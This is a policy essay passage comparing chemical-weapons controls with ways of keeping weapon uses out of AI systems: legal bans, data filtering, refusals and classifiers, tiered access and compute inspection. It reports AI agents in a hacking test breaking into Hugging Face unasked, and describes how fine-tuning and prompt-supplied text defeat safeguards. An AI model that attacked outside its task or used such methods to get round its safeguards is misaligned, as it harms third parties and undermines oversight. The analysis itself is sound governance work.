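Chemical know-how spread slowly because it depended on skilled people and special equipment. Even with stolen blueprints, Brunner Mond needed years to copy BASF's ammonia process. A trained AI model is a file, so it can be copied much faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. The copy works as well as the original, and its new owner can use it without knowing how the developer trained it. Running a large model still takes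 expensive chips, but far fewer than training one.

Because AI models are easy to copy, regulators also lose a clue that chemical inspectors rely on, the quantity someone buys. Iraq needed hundreds of tons of thiodiglycol to make mustard gas on a large scale, far more than an ordinary ink maker would buy. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model needs only one copy, just as an honest user does. The amount of compute they use might reveal a very large project, but a small one could look like any other customer's work.

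This problem mainly concerns open-weight and stolen models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, while a chemical supplier usually loses control of a drum once it is delivered. But the control that lets a company stop misuse can also worry a military customer. In the Anthropic case, the government treated the supplier's continuing influence as a danger. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the Department of War feared people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The court did not require evidence that Anthropic meant harm.

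A second difference is that a chemical works sells its products separately, so a government can allow indigo and forbid mustard gas even if both come from the same plant. A customer with access to an AI model gets many abilities at once, and some of them are hard to tell apart. The ability to find a flaw in a program helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the thief who wants to exploit it. Clark's nuclear example is an easier case because few customers need to know how to build a bomb.

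Chemicals can also cause unintended harm, as the fertilizer at Oppau did in 1921, but unlike AI agents, they cannot select a target or work out how to reach it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company.

One incident during testing shows a weakness in relying on end-use bans, though it does not show how often agents will behave this way. Patel's rule covers the act, because a person who broke into Hugging Face would be committing a crime. But OpenAI was running a test for a lawful purpose, so it is less clear whom the law should punish. The closest chemical precedent is plant safety law, which requires manufacturers to prevent accidents whether or not anyone means harm.

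The incident does not clearly support Aschenbrenner's national project either. Government researchers could also lose control of their agents during a test, and secrecy might make it harder for them to learn of the mistake from outsiders.

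## Separating weapon uses from general AI systems in practice

Whoever controls advanced AI will have to decide which of its uses to allow. Even Aschenbrenner's national project would face this decision once companies began selling civilian versions of its models. Weapon uses could be separated from the rest in four places: in the law, inside the model, at the point of sale, and in the data centres where developers train models. In each of these places, governments or companies have tried something similar with chemicals.

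### Laws against harmful uses

Patel would rely on end-use bans like the one in the Geneva Protocol. Many of the worst uses of AI are already crimes. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must outlaw making chemical weapons on their territory, and that ban applies whether the maker used a textbook or a chatbot. A new law would have the most effect on uses that are still legal, such as some of the government surveillance that worries Patel.

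Such laws work only if someone notices the violation and can identify who committed it. A gas attack leaves victims and chemical traces, but when the OPCW confirmed tear gas in a Ukrainian trench, it did not say who had dropped it. A poison carries no trace of the AI model that helped to design it, so the best evidence of the model's role would often be the developer's records. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of attack, and then deletes it. If an attacker waited three months after asking for help, the record could be gone unless the company had noticed something at the time.

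Courts also need to find someone at fault. Frans van Anraat went to prison because judges found that he knew what Iraq was making from his chemicals. An AI company with millions of customers will seldom know that much about what any of them is doing. And when an AI agent attacks a network without being told to, nobody may have intended the crime.

Even a successful prosecution comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for fraud, but prosecution is a poor defence against a weapon that could kill thousands of people, or against attackers who do not expect to survive.

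### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If the developer removes texts about weapons before pretraining, the model has much less chance to learn about weapons. The nearest chemical precedent is diluting ammonium nitrate, which makes the fertilizer less useful for bombs no matter who buys it.

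In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data. To study the method safely, they tried to remove knowledge that was related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

The filter had two stages. The first searched for keywords taken from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. Documents with at least two of these keywords went to the second stage, where a small AI classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples assessed the whole text. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model.

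The strictest version of the filter used only keywords and removed every document they caught, about 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a final phase of training on more specialized text, the keywords caught 9.36 per cent of documents. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent, because it cleared nearly half of the documents the keywords had caught. A biology textbook and a weapons manual share much of their vocabulary, just as a dye works and a poison gas plant share chemical intermediates.

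The effect of the filtering was hard to measure. The usual test offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a second test in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test, and their general knowledge showed no loss.

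The more important test was whether someone with a copy of the model could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new text. Earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the topics the researchers had removed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful topics, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

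The filter had a serious weakness, because the models could still use a dangerous text if someone included it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous text in the prompt. Something similar happened in Northern Ireland, where the IRA learned to make bombs from diluted fertilizer. But someone who already has the right text may need the model less.

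Later work has mostly supported data filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. *DETER* (2026), which uses filtering as its main baseline, reports that token-level filtering kept more of the useful knowledge and was more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford also note that a developer can train the missing content back in fairly efficiently, while an attacker would need substantial resources to do so. But they warn that dual-use text is hard to classify correctly.

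Filtering may matter even more for specialized scientific models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left some viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is hard to say how much the filtering reduced these abilities.

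*Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of AI safety techniques, argues that a filter that removes dangerous biology from training data could equally remove information that a censor dislikes. If the censor filters a public collection of text, developers who train on it may never learn what is missing.

### Refusals and classifiers

Most developers also add safeguards after pretraining. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but the knowledge usually remains in the model. Classifiers are separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them. Both safeguards resemble a fertilizer dealer's refusal to sell to a suspicious customer, because they leave the product unchanged and depend on recognizing harmful requests.

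When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a request triggers one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happens in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and that some of these requests are harmless.

When real attempts to make a weapon are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the classifiers miss nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one session in 100,000 is a real attempt, and that the classifiers catch every attempt but flag 5 per cent of all sessions. In a million sessions they would flag 50,000, of which only ten would be dangerous. A flag is therefore a fair reason to use a weaker model for one answer, but very weak evidence against the customer.

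Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal one works for many kinds of request. The result is encouraging, but the testers may have missed one. Similar safeguards have failed before, and an attacker with enough time may find a weakness.

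### From toxic molecules to weapon thresholds

In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported an experiment with a model it used to search for drugs. The model normally helped chemists avoid toxic compounds. For a security conference, the researchers made it search for toxic compounds instead, and in less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. German drug laboratories had also switched to searching for toxic compounds during the First World War.

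Urbina and colleagues (2022) described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted. The experiment also did not test whether AI could help with manufacture, where Aum Shinrikyo had failed.

Developers have since begun to test how much general models help with the whole process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

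| Threshold | What the model could do | Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and use, a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Treated as crossed |
| CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |

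To reach these judgements, Anthropic asked experts to work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, while 4 meant the insight of a world-leading expert. Two of the chemists gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it a 0. The biologists' median score was 2, and nobody in the exercise gave it a 4.

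The chemists gave strikingly different ratings to the same model on the same scale. They may have worked on different scenarios or had different levels of skill at using AI. In either case, the average of a few such scores is weak evidence of what a determined group could do.

Another exercise used a beneficial task, protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Each of the five teams paired a biologist with an AI specialist. The graders could not reliably tell plans by plant disease specialists from those by general microbiologists, although the specialists scored slightly higher. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that AI can make up for some missing expertise, at least in writing plans.

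Reviewers also found mistakes that would matter in a laboratory, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures the model had guessed. The model was too optimistic about its plans until challenged, and users without the expertise to challenge it tended to carry its errors forward. Anthropic cited such errors, a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement as reasons for placing the model below CB-2.

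*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the report, accepts that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticizes how Anthropic decides this. As models pass the formal tests, the reviewer says, evaluations have become "vibe checks". The reviewer trusts Anthropic to do these responsibly but would not trust most of its competitors. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by setting its thresholds in kilograms and tonnes, which an inspector can remeasure. An AI company judges the danger of its own product and loses sales if its judgment is too strict.

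### One model with two levels of access

A developer that finds a model dangerous in some people's hands can offer different versions to different customers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have the same parameters. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only customers in Anthropic's trusted access programmes can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anthropic vets these customers and relaxes the safeguards separately for each field, so approval for life sciences work does not automatically loosen the cybersecurity safeguards.

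OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing two days later. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI has given only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

The two companies grade cyber risks differently. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was close to, but below, its own highest level. The LessWrong reviewer doubts this and thinks the model is probably about as dangerous as Astra, though he adds that Anthropic has applied safeguards as if it were. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lists sarin in Schedule 1 whichever company makes it.

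The chemical counterpart of tiered access is a licence to buy concentrated ammonium nitrate or a controlled precursor. Licensing works if the seller can tell honest customers from dangerous ones. This can fail, as it did when Anders Breivik used a farm business to buy fertilizer for his bomb. AI companies cannot leave this task to the model, so staff have to check customers before giving them access. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 model did.

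Vetting that is too strict excludes people who could use the model for defence. By June 2026 Anthropic had given about 200 organizations early access to its most capable cyber models through Project Glasswing. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that access for 200 organizations "barely moves the needle", and that defenders could match attackers' speed only if everyone could check their own software. His argument is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience, but it assumes that defenders will repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

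Tiered access has another weakness when both tiers use the same parameters. A thief who copied the parameters would get all of the model's abilities, because the classifiers are separate programs. Filtering the training data could solve this, but training a separate filtered model for every type of customer would be very expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper way to separate sensitive knowledge from the rest of a model. They add small modules to the model and train each one on a single sensitive field, such as virology or nuclear physics, while the main part of the model learns everything else. Removing a module before use takes away most of what the model knows about that module's field. One training run can therefore supply several versions of the model, and producing five versions this way cost a fifth as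 much as training five separate models.

In a first test with children's stories, their model learned the topics it was supposed to keep almost as well as a model trained on everything. On one topic it was supposed to forget, it performed like an ordinary model that had completed 61 per cent of its training, while a filtered model performed like one that had completed 65 per cent. Some ability remained in both because stories on different topics have a lot in common, as do medical virology and weapons research.

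The method also worked with real scientific texts and in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues tested its resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier method of making two versions of a model in one training run, but tests it only on Spanish and ordinary biology. These methods are promising, but no public test shows that they would keep a leading model from helping with a weapon.

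### Counting and inspecting compute

Compute is the only one of the four places with a physical object to inspect. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, name the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of the models for a system that could stop dangerously large training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses which tools for such a system already work. The table compares their proposals with the Convention's rules.

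| Task | Chemicals under the Convention | Compute in the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what needs control | Three Schedules, ranked by danger and commercial use | Size thresholds for training runs and groups of chips |
| Counting | Tonnes made, used and traded | Chips in a registry and hours of use |
| Following sales | Declarations of imports and exports | Records of each chip's owners and identity checks on cloud customers |
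| Checking on site | Visits to declared plants, sometimes with samples | Audits of data centres and their usage records |

The history of arms control gives some support for inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the OPCW with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly broke that treaty until defectors exposed its programme. The United States rejected a proposal to verify the treaty, partly to protect company secrets, and inspections of data centres would raise the same concern.

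Thresholds for AI are usually set in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A data centre performing 10²⁰ operations a second, another common threshold, would reach that total in about 28 hours at full speed, so it is reasonable to declare large data centres. But the compute used for the leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit soon covers many more models than intended.

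Cloud companies already record how many chips their customers use and for how long. Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody has tested this systematically against customers who try to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but other evidence is needed to tell AI training from a climate simulation. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips would be more reliable, but might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely.

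Even perfect meters would measure only how much computing someone had done. The same chips can train a medical model or one for designing poisons, and both might use the same amount of electricity. An inspector would have to examine the data, the programs or the finished model to learn the purpose, and this would expose a company's most valuable secrets. Compute therefore resembles the capacity Lefebure feared in the German dye industry, because an observer can infer little from either about how its owner will use it.

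Quantity is also a poor guide to danger. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times its parameters times its training tokens. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, this gives:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

That is about 1/440 of the European threshold. Fine-tuning one of them on 300 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/800,000 of the threshold. Rules based on compute could therefore cover the training of a leading model but not the adaptation of an existing one for a harmful purpose.

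These rules are best suited to limiting how powerful AI becomes, which is what Al Ramiah and colleagues want. A global limit on training would slow medical models as well as dangerous ones, much as the Allied limits of 1946 held back ordinary German production.

### What a published model changes

All four separations weaken once a developer publishes a model's parameters. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, based on estimates from the year before. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months. Epoch measured general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for skills relevant to weapons.

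Laws against harmful uses still apply to people who run a published model, but no company has a record of their requests. These users can switch off the classifiers and train away the refusals. Vetting customers also achieves little if an equally capable model is free to download. Compute inspectors might notice the original training but not the use of a copy, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

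Filtering lasts better than the other safeguards because every copy of a filtered model lacks the missing knowledge. A developer could publish a filtered model and keep the unfiltered one for vetted customers. This would work only until another developer published an unfiltered model of similar ability.

Restricting access can still be worthwhile when an equivalent model will soon be public. If a restricted model finds flaws in widely used software, the software's makers have at least a few months to repair them before attackers can search for them with a public model. A few months would help much less against a chemical weapon, because no similar repair would protect people from a new poison.

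The table matches each AI measure with its closest chemical precedent.

| Chemical measure | AI counterpart | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using gas | Laws against harmful uses | Someone can detect the act, identify the culprit and punish them |
| Diluted fertilizer | Filtered training data | The dangerous knowledge can be separated from the useful knowledge and is hard to put back |
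| Dealers who refuse suspicious orders | Refusal training and classifiers | The developer keeps control of the model, and the safeguards recognize harmful requests |
| Licences for buyers | Different access for different customers | Vetting works, and no equally capable model is freely available |
| Schedules of dangerous chemicals | Developers' weapon thresholds | Tests reflect real danger, and developers report the results honestly |
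| Declarations and plant inspections | Chip registries and data centre audits | Dangerous models need a great deal of compute, and inspectors have another way to learn its purpose |
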